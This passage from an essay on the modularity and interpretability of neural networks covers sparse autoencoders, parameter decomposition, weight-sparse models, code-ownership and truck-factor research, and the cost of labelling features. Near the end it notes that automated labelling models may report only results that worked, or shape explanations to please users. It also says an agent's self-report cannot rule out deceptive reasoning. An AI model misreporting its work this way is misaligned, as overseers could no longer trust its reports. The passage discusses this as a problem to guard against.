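Here W is the strength of the connections that leave cluster Xᵢ, and vol is the total strength of all its members' connections. With 12 clusters, the n-cut ranges from 0, for clusters with no connections between them, to 12. If the clusters were of equal size and connections were spread evenly regardless of cluster, about eleven-twelfths of each cluster's connection strength would go to other clusters, giving an n-cut of about 11. Before training, the simple networks in the study had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4.

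Training usually lowered the n-cut, but a few large weights could produce clusters by chance. To test for this, the researchers randomly shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network 50 times and clustered the results. Simple networks trained with dropout, a technique that disables random neurons during training, typically had a lower n-cut than their shuffled versions, and often lower than all 50. Medium-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, mostly had n-cuts no lower than their shuffled versions unless the researchers had combined dropout with pruning, the removal of weak connections. Larger networks that other groups had trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, reliably had a lower n-cut than 99 of 100 shuffled versions.

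The researchers also squeezed two images of digits side by side into one picture and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum. A network can do this by processing each half separately and then combining the results. In a control task, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. Relative to their shuffles, the networks that added were more clusterable than the controls, which fits the idea that independent subtasks produce separate parts. However, their absolute n-cuts were no lower than those of the controls.

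A trained network can be more clusterable than a shuffled one and still not be very modular. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which reports earlier experiments with the same approach, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The n-cut also doesn't measure what the clusters do. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that modularity in graph theory differs in important ways from the functional modularity that engineers want. A cluster of strongly connected neurons resembles one of Simon's rooms with thick walls, but it may not have a function that anyone can describe, and the n-cut doesn't measure whether it hides anything from the rest of the network.

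Filan and colleagues deliberately made networks more clusterable. One method added a penalty during training, based on the eigenvalues of the connection graph's Laplacian, that is low when the graph is easy to divide. Another, which needed less computation, assigned the neurons to groups before training, then strengthened the initial weights within groups and weakened those between them. The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. But because the eigenvalues take a lot of computation for large networks, the researchers tested it only on a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which classified images of digits shrunk to 7×7 pixels. Shah had predicted that developers who insisted on modular construction would fall behind their rivals, and this test is too small to show whether he was right about language models.

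### Features from sparse autoencoders

Most recent work looks for features rather than neurons. Features correspond to a program's variables, so even a perfect list of them would not be a list of modules. Transcoders bring researchers closer to identifying modules. They resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what a layer computes, so each of their features represents a small piece of the computation. Both methods have taught researchers a good deal about the representations inside language models, but they share several problems, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the known failures of sparse autoencoders.

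When researchers enlarge the dictionary, broad features tend to break up into narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. A feature for dogs, for example, might split into features for puppies, guide dogs and dogs in cartoons. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features on their small model. The number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary, and a further check indicated that the extra features came from splitting and were not new discoveries. In the extreme case, a dictionary could hold one feature for every example in the training data and describe each example perfectly. The number of parts that researchers find therefore depends heavily on the size of the dictionary they choose.

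Feature absorption is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on a feature's name. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "snake" by perpendicular directions u and v, each of length 1. When the text mentions a snake, the activations contain u + v. A sparse autoencoder could represent this with two features at strength 1, for a total strength of 2, or with a single feature along u + v at strength √2, about 1.41. Training penalises the sum of the strengths, so it favours the single feature. The "animal" feature is then active for dogs and horses but not for snakes. A researcher who tested it on a few dozen common animals would probably name it "animal", which would be inaccurate for snakes.

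Sparse autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained, and the missing part matters. One way to measure its importance is to replace the original activations with the autoencoder's output, then find the point in training at which the network predicted text equally badly. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a result of this kind for GPT-4. When the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features replaced one layer's activations, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 10% of its training compute. Although the first tenth of training produces most of a model's fluency, this is still a large loss from changing a single layer.

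Barez and colleagues also list instability across seeds, the random numbers that set an autoencoder's starting values. Two autoencoders that differ only in their seed can learn different features from the same network, whereas two engineers who open the same repository see the same files. Two interpretability teams that started with different seeds might have no common list of parts to divide between them, and a team that retrained its autoencoder could lose track of parts it had already studied. An organisation could keep using one dictionary, but that choice would be a convention rather than a discovery about the network.

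Hendrycks and Hiscott report that Google DeepMind deprioritized its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025 after disappointing results. The method had, for instance, done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. That result concerns usefulness for one task and is not direct evidence about modularity. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) is more relevant, as it criticizes activation-based methods for not yet providing "a canonical way to factor the model itself".

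### Components of the parameters

Activations change with the input while parameters stay fixed, so some researchers have tried dividing the parameters. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced this approach in January 2025, but its method required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for larger models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the approach more practical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, though they still worked with small models. In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a further version, VPD, to the four-layer language model described above.

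VPD writes each table of weights as a sum of very simple tables, W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …, plus a remainder that training keeps small. Each term, called a subcomponent, reads the activations along one direction, V, and writes along another, U. There can be more terms than the table has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, from 0 to 1. Training favors decompositions in which few subcomponents are important at a time.

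VPD's criterion treats subcomponents as unimportant only if they can be weakened or removed in any combination without changing the output much. Suppose two parts cancel each other's effects, like the two faulty climate modules that together gave the right warming. Removing either one alone changes the output, but removing both does not. A test that only removed both together would call them unimportant, whereas VPD is meant to count both as important.

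Bushnaq and colleagues use an invented example to show why a looser test is inadequate. For each text in a collection, someone could make up a separate component that reproduces the network's output on that text, and declare all the other components unimportant for that text. Such a decomposition would be perfectly accurate and very sparse, but it would amount to a giant lookup table that a person could construct without looking inside the network. The strict test rules it out because the components made up for other texts would interfere if left switched on.

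The test also means that if one set of VPD components explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second, both explanations should still hold when the two sets are combined. Collective understanding needs this property because it would let researchers study different behaviours separately and then put their accounts together.

In the small model, VPD found about 10,000 subcomponents in use. On average, 205 of them (about 2%) were important for any one token. Many had roles that are easy to describe, such as responding to the word "it" or to coordinating conjunctions like "and" and "but". When the researchers gave the method between half and four times its original capacity, it still used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents (by a slightly different count), so the number of parts did not depend on how many they allowed. They also changed the model's predictions of emoticons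 by editing a single subcomponent by hand, much as an engineer might fix a fault by editing one file.

It is less clear that the unimportant subcomponents can be ignored. The table shows the model's error in predicting text with different subcomponents switched on, and the share of the original training compute at which it had the same error.

| Subcomponents switched on | Prediction error | Share of training compute |
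|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each at a random strength no lower than its importance | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The model did noticeably better with the unimportant subcomponents at random strengths than with all of them off, so together they contribute something. In a harsher test, an optimiser searched for the most harmful way to weaken them. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, by which point the original behaviour was gone. Altering enough of the parts that looked irrelevant to an input, in just the wrong way, could therefore ruin the output.

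Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a good decomposition must survive every such attack, because an optimiser can exploit faint noise in idle parts, in combinations that would almost never occur otherwise. They suggest requiring robustness only to the changes people are likely to make, though they say they do not know how much robustness is needed before separate explanations can be combined. Their standard seems reasonable for repairs, but anyone trying to rule out a catastrophe has more reason to worry about rare combinations.

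Another limit is that the model is tiny by current standards. Its subcomponents also interact through non-linear functions, so the effect of two together can differ from the sum of their separate effects, and the researchers say they have not yet explained these interactions. VPD had a clear lead over transcoders in accuracy for a given number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but that clear lead disappeared when the researchers matched the objectives.

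### Networks trained to come apart

Developers can train a network so that its parts are easier to separate, instead of searching for modules after training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few input and output connections.

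They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on its task.

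The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those nine, so even in this very clean example most of the connections lead to something other than the circuit's own task. Gao and colleagues thought 41 was few enough that someone could perhaps trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. A circuit that counts nested brackets is much less self-contained. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

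These examples probably make the method look better than it is. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, then explained them by hand, which took about a day's work each. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers broader support, with evidence that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in a dense model.

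A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense one of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect part of this gap to remain and conclude that nobody will be able to train frontier models this way. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These results support Shah's prediction that modular construction makes networks less efficient much more than the experiments with shrunken digits did.

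One way to get around this problem is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early test, researchers changed a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, then carried the change across the bridge. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test, on colons and line breaks, had a weaker effect.

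Developers can also choose in advance where a network will store a particular capability. In gradient routing, they label some of the training examples, such as those about dangerous viruses, and let those examples change only a chosen set of weights. They can later delete those weights, ideally removing the capability. Isolating one capability is a narrower goal than making the whole network modular, and it resembles Parnas's practice of assigning a decision to one module before anyone writes the code. Gradient routing works only for capabilities that developers have thought of and can recognise in the data. Deleting the weights also removes anything else the model has stored there, and the more it has stored, the more its performance drops.

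### A common format in the middle layers

Modules need interfaces as well as boundaries, and Gurnee and colleagues describe something that resembles an interface. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they found the direction in the residual stream that, averaged over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token immediately or later. Their "J-space" is the set of points that can be described by combining a few of these directions. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it carries recognisable content from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the output. This content is often concepts found in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, while the model read buggy code, the J-space showed that it had detected the bug.

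Many parts of the network use this format. The blocks that process each token amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small set of attention heads specialised in copying J-space content from one token to later ones. When the researchers suppressed the most active J-space directions, the model still classified the sentiment of text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. But heavy suppression reduced its accuracy almost to zero on problems that require two silent steps of reasoning.

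Gurnee and colleagues borrow the name "global workspace" from a neuroscience theory in which specialised processors work in isolation and share selected results through a common space. They found evidence of the common space, but they say explicitly that they do not show that the rest of the computation consists of isolated modules.

The J-space is therefore more like a file format that many programs can read than an interface in Parnas's sense. Parnas's interfaces limited what a programmer had to know because other modules could use a module only through its interface. The parts of a transformer can also communicate outside the J-space. At a typical moment it holds about 25 active directions, which account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. A common format could still help groups of researchers who study different circuits,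 since they could describe part of what passes between those circuits in the same words.

### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect these difficulties. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak, non-linear connections, and that scientists do not understand such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists do not track molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. They recommend a top-down approach called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or weaken them, for example to make a model more honest.

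They also argue that frontier models are too large for a short explanation to be complete. A model's weights take up terabytes, whereas an explanation that a person can hold in mind might have to fit into a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, the model could have been far smaller. A short explanation must therefore leave out the exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases.

The argument that large networks are too big to understand assumes that one person must understand the whole thing, which would also rule out understanding Linux. If a network had thousands of modules, its explanation could run to thousands of documents, with different people responsible for each. Hendrycks and Hiscott have a good case against short summaries of large models, but it applies to collective understanding only if the networks lack modules.

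The harder part of the dispute is whether trained networks have modules or, in Herbert Simon's terms, whether they are nearly decomposable. The weather analogy can support either side, since meteorologists ignore molecules but divide the atmosphere into processes. The answer depends on whether the weak connections between parts can be neglected or add up. The VPD results are mixed on this point. Only about 2% of the subcomponents were important for a given token, as expected in a divisible system, but the wrong combination of the other 98% could destroy the output.

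Hendrycks and Hiscott note that removing whole layers from a model often leaves its behaviour much the same, and they infer that individual components reveal little compared with the organisation between them. But the same result would occur if the layers were weakly connected or duplicated each other's work, and the finding does not distinguish between these explanations.

The weight-sparse models provide a small but direct counterexample about exceptions. The bracket-counting circuit works by averaging a signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model miscount its brackets. When they tested this, the complete model failed as predicted, and so did dense models of similar ability. Explaining the mechanism led them to an exception they could easily have missed by testing ordinary lists.

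Results for large models are less encouraging. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, does one task. They identified components that seemed to be involved, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The successes with sparse weights and VPD came after Hendrycks and Hiscott's May 2025 article, and both involve models far smaller than Chinchilla. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

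The physicist Jamie Simon, with Kunin and colleagues (2026), gives a more general reply in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They argue that researchers can measure every weight and activation, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. They add that simple laws already describe some properties of networks, such as how a model's performance improves with its size and training data. These laws are evidence against the claim that complex systems have no simple description. They are much weaker evidence for modules, because they describe averages over a whole network, which is close to the level of analysis that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Such a law could predict a network's average error very accurately without showing that the network would behave differently when given the factors of RSA-2048.

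As a compromise, Gao and colleagues propose explaining only part of a frontier model's behaviour. Researchers would train a sparse model, connected to the large one by bridges, on a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception or refusal. They could then divide up and closely study the large model's behaviour in those situations without mapping the rest. The approach depends on choosing the right situations, because researchers would miss a mechanism for deception that is active only in others.

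## Ownership of parts and the people it takes

Dividing a system into parts saves work only if somebody takes charge of each part. Parnas called a module "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", as Nagappan, Murphy and Basili recall in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008). Software organisations assign ownership of each part to named people, who are responsible for it and whom everyone else expects to know it.

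### Maintainers and reviewers

The Linux kernel's developers record these assignments in MAINTAINERS, a text file in the source code. Each entry covers one subsystem or driver and lists its maintainers and their email addresses, the mailing list where people discuss the code, the files that belong to it, and its status. "Supported" means an employer pays someone to look after the code, and "Maintained" means someone looks after it, paid or not. "Odd Fixes" means the maintainer has little time for it. "Orphan" means it has no maintainer, although it may still be in the kernel and running on people's machines.

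A developer who wants to change a sound driver can run a script that compares the files she has edited with these entries and lists the people to contact. She emails them the change, and they may ask for corrections. If the maintainer accepts it, he signs it and sends it along with other changes to the maintainer of a larger subsystem or to Linus Torvalds, who decides what goes into the release. No one could read 14,344 changesets closely in ten weeks, so Torvalds mostly relies on the maintainers below him. A developer who gets no answer, or can't settle a disagreement, can take the matter to the next maintainer up. Many companies keep a similar file on the code-hosting site GitHub, which they set to block any change until an owner of the affected files approves it.

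Ownership gives people who don't know the code someone to ask. It also lets the owner veto changes, so she hears of them before they make her knowledge out of date. But someone can be listed as an owner without knowing the code well, so researchers have looked for better evidence of who knows it in the record of who changed what.

### The truck factor

The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble. The name comes from imagining that a truck hits them, and some researchers call it the bus factor instead. In 1994, before programmers had the term, an employee of a US government standards institute asked the Python mailing list to imagine reading that Guido van Rossum, the language's creator, had died. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was that it depended on van Rossum.

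Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculated the number from a project's history of changes. For each file, they gave every developer a degree of authorship (DOA), using weights from earlier experiments:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for everyone else. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number that other people have made. Creating a file adds nearly as much to the score as seven later changes. Other people's changes reduce the score, but each one reduces it by less than the one before because of the logarithm.

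Suppose Ana created a file and has changed it five times since, while Ben has changed it ten times and Cho once. Ana's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 5 − 0.321 × ln 12, or 4.41. Ben scores 4.31 and Cho 2.57. To count as an author, a developer must score at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file. Ana and Ben therefore count as authors, and Cho does not.

Avelino and colleagues then removed the developer who was an author of the most files, checked how many files still had an author, and repeated this until fewer than half did. The truck factor is the number of developers removed. Suppose a project has ten files, and Ana is an author of files 1 to 6, Ben of files 5 to 8, and Cho of files 9 and 10.

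| Who has left | Files that still have an author | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 to 10 | 100% |
| Ana | 5 to 10 | 60% |
| Ana and Ben | 9 and 10 | 20% |

The truck factor is 2, but the 50% threshold is lenient. Once Ana leaves, nobody knows files 1 to 4, yet the project still passes. If one of those files checked users' passwords, the project's owners would have good reason to worry as soon as Ana left.

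Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular GitHub projects. The truck factor was 1 in 45 projects and 2 in another 42, so 65% of all 133 depended on one or two people, though many more had usually contributed. Backbone, a JavaScript library, had 248 developers, but only six were authors of any file, and its truck factor was 2.

Linux had the highest truck factor, 57, and the next highest was 23. The researchers left out the kernel's drivers because the rest of the kernel does not depend on them. Even so, thousands of people had worked on the remaining files.

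Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, shows how much such exclusions can matter. More than 5,000 people had contributed to it, and its files included thousands of "formulas", short recipes for installing particular programs. With the formulas included, its truck factor was 250, meaning that 250 contributors would have to leave before most of the files had no author. The truck factor fell to 2 when the formulas were excluded and only the program that uses them was counted. A high truck factor can therefore mean that many people each know something small, while hardly anyone knows the part that everything else depends on.

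The researchers also asked the developers whether they agreed. Among clear answers, 84% accepted at least partly that the people on the list were the project's main developers. Only 53% accepted that losing them would put the project in trouble, and most of those who disagreed said that somebody else could take over. Homebrew-Cask, for example, had already lost its main author without serious difficulty. One developer credited thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers. But PocketHub, an app in which one developer had written 78% of the files, was almost inactive after his employer stopped maintaining it.

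*Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of 1,932 open-source projects, 16% of which had lost all their key developers. Other people had continued the work in 41% of those cases. Jabrayilzade and colleagues point out that some of the rest may have failed because nobody needed them any more. The 41% figure therefore probably understates how often a determined group could have taken over.

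Change histories are also an imperfect guide to knowledge. A senior engineer who writes hardly any code but reviews everyone else's may know more about the project than anyone. Jabrayilzade and colleagues added code reviews and meetings to the formula and gave older contributions less weight. On 13 projects at the software company JetBrains, their estimates were only slightly closer to the engineers' own than those from Avelino's method. Change histories can also overstate knowledge. A developer of the programming language Clojure told Avelino and colleagues that even the original author has to approach old enough code with "essentially fresh eyes".

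A project's truck factor can vary several-fold with the method used to calculate it. *Guiding Effort Allocation in Open-Source Software Projects Using Bus Factor Analysis* (Lisan and Norris, 2024) reports four calculations for Hypre, a scientific computing library with 34 contributors, which gave truck factors of 5, 10, 12 and 29. The project itself estimated that it had 17 key developers and could lose three. The 29 came from a random search that Lisan and Norris had shortened from 1,000 tries to ten for each group size, and a short search can easily miss a small group whose departure would seriously harm the project. But the calculations were also too high for the two other projects where Lisan and Norris could compare them with developers' estimates. For PETSc, another scientific library, the calculations gave 28 and 32, while its developers thought the project could lose four people.

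Developers in that study were more worried than its calculations suggested they should be, and those in Avelino's were often less worried, so the exact numbers deserve little confidence. The general pattern is easier to believe. In most of these projects, a handful of people understood most of the code, and far fewer contributors shared that understanding than the long list of names suggested. The Linux kernel, which people compare with neural networks, is unusually well staffed, so it is not a typical example.

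### Whether ownership improves the code

Concentrated knowledge looks like a weakness when people leave. While they stay, it may be an advantage.

Bird, Nagappan and colleagues studied the compiled binaries of Windows Vista and Windows 7 in *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011). They defined a minor contributor to a binary as a developer who had made less than 5% of its changes. Binaries with more minor contributors tended to have more faults before release and more failures afterwards. The relationship was strong, and ownership still helped to explain the faults after the researchers accounted for size and other properties of the code. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (2010), an earlier report by Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, found similar relationships in Vista, the Firefox browser and Eclipse, a programming tool, though their strength varied.

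Nagappan and colleagues had already studied the organisation behind Vista. They described each of 3,404 binaries by eight measures, such as the number of engineers who had worked on it, the number of those who had left the company, and the level of the lowest manager whose staff had made three-quarters of the edits. They used these measures to predict which binaries would fail in the six months after release, and compared the predictions with those from more familiar measures.

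| Basis of the prediction | Flagged binaries that did fail | Failing binaries that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests ran | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational measures did best on both counts. However, they include the number of edits to each binary, which is also one of the measures of change, so not all of their success is due to how Microsoft arranged its staff. Difficult code may also attract more engineers and contain more faults.

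The same study found that an average of 31 engineers worked on each older binary for Vista, and only two of them had worked on that binary for the previous release, Windows Server 2003. Another 15 had contributed to earlier versions of Windows. The study quotes the software engineer Fred Brooks's formula for the number of pairs who might need to talk to each other, N(N − 1)/2, which gives 465 for 31 people. In most of those pairs, both people would have been new to the binary.

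Researchers who repeated the work on ownership got mixed results. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (2014), by Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, studied seven open-source Java systems and found that size predicted faults better than ownership did. In one system, part of Eclipse, the correlation between minor contributors and faults was 0.77 for packages (groups of related files), but it fell to 0.47 when the researchers controlled for size. They counted only correlations above 0.5 as significant, and concluded that ownership had no relationship with faults once they allowed for size. A correlation of 0.47 is still fairly substantial, so their conclusion depends partly on the cut-off. In another system, packages with a more dominant owner had more faults when the researchers counted changes since the last release, but fewer when they counted the whole history. According to *Governing the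 Commons* (2024), a later paper by Foucault and others did find that ownership was related to quality, but less important than size or the number of recent changes.

In *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015) thought the method explained part of the disagreement. Foucault and colleagues had applied the 5% threshold to single files as well as packages. A file needs at least 20 changes before anyone can have made as little as 5% of them, which means many files could have had no minor contributors. Greiler and colleagues raised the threshold to 50% and studied files and directories in Windows, Exchange and two versions of Office. Ownership was again related to bug fixes. Three-quarters of the files their model flagged as faulty really were, but it found only 38% of the faulty files, compared with 60% of the faulty directories.

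None of these studies shows that assigning a strong owner to a file would reduce its faults. *Code Ownership* (2024) notes that nobody had tested whether faults became less likely after an organisation enforced strong ownership. The best guess is that enforcing strong ownership helps somewhat in large companies, where the correlations are strongest.

If concentrated ownership reduces faults, managers face an awkward choice, because it also leaves fewer people who know each part. Microsoft's Office group encouraged people to move around the organisation, which spread ownership of the code more widely. Greiler and colleagues also point out that a binary with many contributors may contain hundreds of files that each have one engineer. Someone who needed help with one of those files would have only one person to ask.

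### Nobody to put on the list

Nobody created a trained network's neurons or edited its weights by hand, so a faithful application of Avelino's method would find no author for any part of it and give it a truck factor of 0. Jabrayilzade and colleagues define the bus factor problem as the moment when this number reaches zero, which usually happens after a project has lost people, whereas a network starts at zero.

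People at AI companies own things that go into a network. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024), a review of the research, found discussions of ownership for nine kinds of software artefact, most often code. An AI company can likewise assign an owner to a dataset, a training program or a set of tests. These owners may know a great deal about how the company made the network, but they usually know much less about what a particular group of weights does.

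The company could still assign people to study parts of the network. They would be like programmers taking over an abandoned project, and the 41% recovery rate for such projects is mildly encouraging. But those programmers inherited code with names, and often comments and tests. *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (2023) reports that people who have contributed little to a piece of code resolve issues in it more slowly when its quality is low. Newcomers get even less help from a network's weights than from badly written code.

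Owners would also lose the kernel maintainer's power to refuse changes to a subsystem, because every step of training can alter all the weights together and no one can sensibly review each adjustment. This doesn't matter while the network stays fixed, and its owners are then better off than kernel maintainers because nobody is changing the system as they study it. When the company trains the network further, each owner has to find out how much of what she knew is still true.

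### The bill for human labour

In a 2020 exchange with Filan, Shah first suggested that understanding a network might cost 100 times as much as training it. Filan replied that this figure was too high if it came from OpenAI's work on image recognition, because that work had also taught researchers what to look for. Shah admitted that he had "pulled a number out of nowhere" and said that an estimate based on existing work would be far higher. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years on one image classifier, which came to $2.5 million at $250,000 per person-year. Training such a classifier cost about $50, so understanding it had cost about 50,000 times as much.

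Shah listed several reasons why the ratio might be too high. Including researchers' time in the cost of training would at most halve the ratio, as would including the trial runs that developers use to choose their settings. Including data collection might reduce it by a factor of ten. With all three reductions in full, the ratio would still be 1,250. Before Shah made this estimate, Filan had suggested that training costs probably grow faster than network size. If the cost of understanding grew only in proportion to size, the ratio would fall as networks got bigger. Shah found this plausible but doubted it would happen.

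Training budgets have risen enormously since then, so Shah's ratio is now mainly of historical interest. A calculation with a larger model gives a better idea of the staff required. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. If a person could examine and name each feature in five minutes, the whole dictionary would take about 2.8 million hours, or about 1,570 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year.

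About 65% of the features in that dictionary did not activate on a sample of ten million tokens, so the calculation should leave them out. The remaining 12 million or so would take about 550 person-years.

Neither figure is impossible. If the 2,141 developers of Linux 6.19 worked on the dictionary full-time, they could name all 34 million features in about nine months. At Shah's rate of pay, the work would cost roughly $390 million. That is a lot of money, but it is only about four times the cost of a $100 million training run, a ratio far below 50,000.

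The money would pay only for a list of feature names. The dictionary covered activations at a single point about halfway through the model, and other layers would need their own dictionaries. In five minutes, a person could also miss an exception, such as an "animal" feature not activating for snakes.

The larger omission is how features interact. A feature for danger might make a model more cautious in one sentence and less so in another, depending on whether a feature for negation is also active. Nobody could learn this by studying either feature alone. Brooks's formula for pairs of engineers also applies to features. Twelve million features form about 70 trillion pairs, and examining each pair for five minutes would take more than three billion person-years.

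Nobody would try to study every pair of features, because most pairs seldom occur together or have no effect on each other. In Anthropic's dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active at a time on average, which still allows up to about 45,000 pairs for one token. Researchers can use interventions to find the few pairs that matter for a given answer, but this can take hours even for a short text. Even the simple circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse models took about a day each to explain. The effort needed to understand a network therefore depends on how many interactions matter, and researchers can infer very little about that from the number of features.

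### Machines that write the labels

Language models can name features, so few organisations would hire a thousand people to do it. Barez and colleagues describe the usual method, which follows work by OpenAI researchers in 2023. One model takes texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes a label, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". Another model receives only the label and some new texts, and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each text. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. A low score leads to another attempt at the label.

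The OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. Only a little over 1,000 of the labels scored 0.8 or more. This was a severe test of the method, though, because polysemantic neurons are hard to describe in a phrase. Later researchers have mostly applied the method to features from sparse autoencoders.

A high score can also hide an important mistake. Suppose a researcher tests the "animal" feature on 1,000 texts, of which 98 mention only ordinary animals, two mention only snakes, and the rest mention no animals. The feature is active on the 98 but not on the two. The label "animals" predicts activity on all 100. If each activation is counted as either on or off, the label's predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with the real activations, even though they are wrong for both snake texts. The score would be just as high if those exceptions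 were the dangerous cases.

Machine labour is attractive because it is much cheaper. If each label cost one cent, to take an illustrative figure, all 34 million would cost $340,000, less than a thousandth of the bill for people. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have also begun to automate the explanation of whole circuits, which addresses the problem of interactions more directly. Some systems published in 2026 search for features, propose explanations, audit them and test them by intervening on the model, which is much of what an owner does when investigating a fault.

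Barez and colleagues warn that these systems can make mistakes on a scale that people seldom do. Researchers have different habits and blind spots, so one may notice what another has missed, but a single model with a systematic error will repeat it across every feature it labels. Models may also report only the results that worked, or shape an explanation to suit what a user seems to want. If developers then use the explanations to improve the model that writes them, its mistakes could become harder to spot with each round.

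One proposed safeguard is to have experts check a random sample of the labels, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones automatic tests have already flagged or approved. For 34 million features, that would be 1.7 million labels. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 79 person-years, which a large company could manage. The sample would give a very good estimate of how many labels were wrong, but it would be much less useful for finding a few that mattered. If ten features were dangerous and all ten had misleading labels, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

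### Agents as owners

If a company had one AI model label every feature, and the model counted as the author of its labels, Avelino's method would give a truck factor of 1, because removing the model would leave no feature with an author. The company might retire the model, or discover that it had misread a whole class of features. Barez and colleagues recommend that organisations record which version of a system produced each explanation and repeat the analysis when the system or the network changes. Using several models from different developers would also help, as long as the models did not share the same weaknesses.

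People could still work quite well with agents as owners. An engineer who wanted to know what a circuit did would ask the agent responsible for it, much as the programmers of the 1977 telephone switch asked George. They could check his answers by connecting the old equipment and listening, and the engineer can test the agent's answers too. If the agent tells her that a feature causes the model to misread dates, she can suppress the feature and see whether the mistake disappears. For repairs of this kind, it is reasonable to credit the people and agents together with understanding the network, because the people can test what the agents tell them.

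The same claim is harder to defend when the agents report that they have found nothing dangerous, because no single experiment would confirm it. The engineer would have to trust that the agents had looked in the right places, recognised what they saw and reported it honestly. If the agents are language models, these are among the things she wanted to establish about the network itself. Barez and colleagues hold that a model's report on itself is not enough to establish the absence of deceptive reasoning or hidden objectives. A report from an agent built from a different model is better evidence, but people would still need independent evidence that the agent is reliable.

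A company could disclose which parts only an agent has examined by giving them a separate status in a list like the Linux kernel's MAINTAINERS file. If people checked 5% of the labels, the other 95% would carry that status.

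## Documentation and the knowledge that is never written down

When the owner of a module leaves, she can hand over the code and all her documentation, and her successor may still be unable to work on the module as she did. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur offered an explanation that programmers still argue about. He held that the main result of programming is the knowledge programmers build up, which he called the theory of the program. He regarded the code and documents as secondary and thought they could never contain all of this knowledge.

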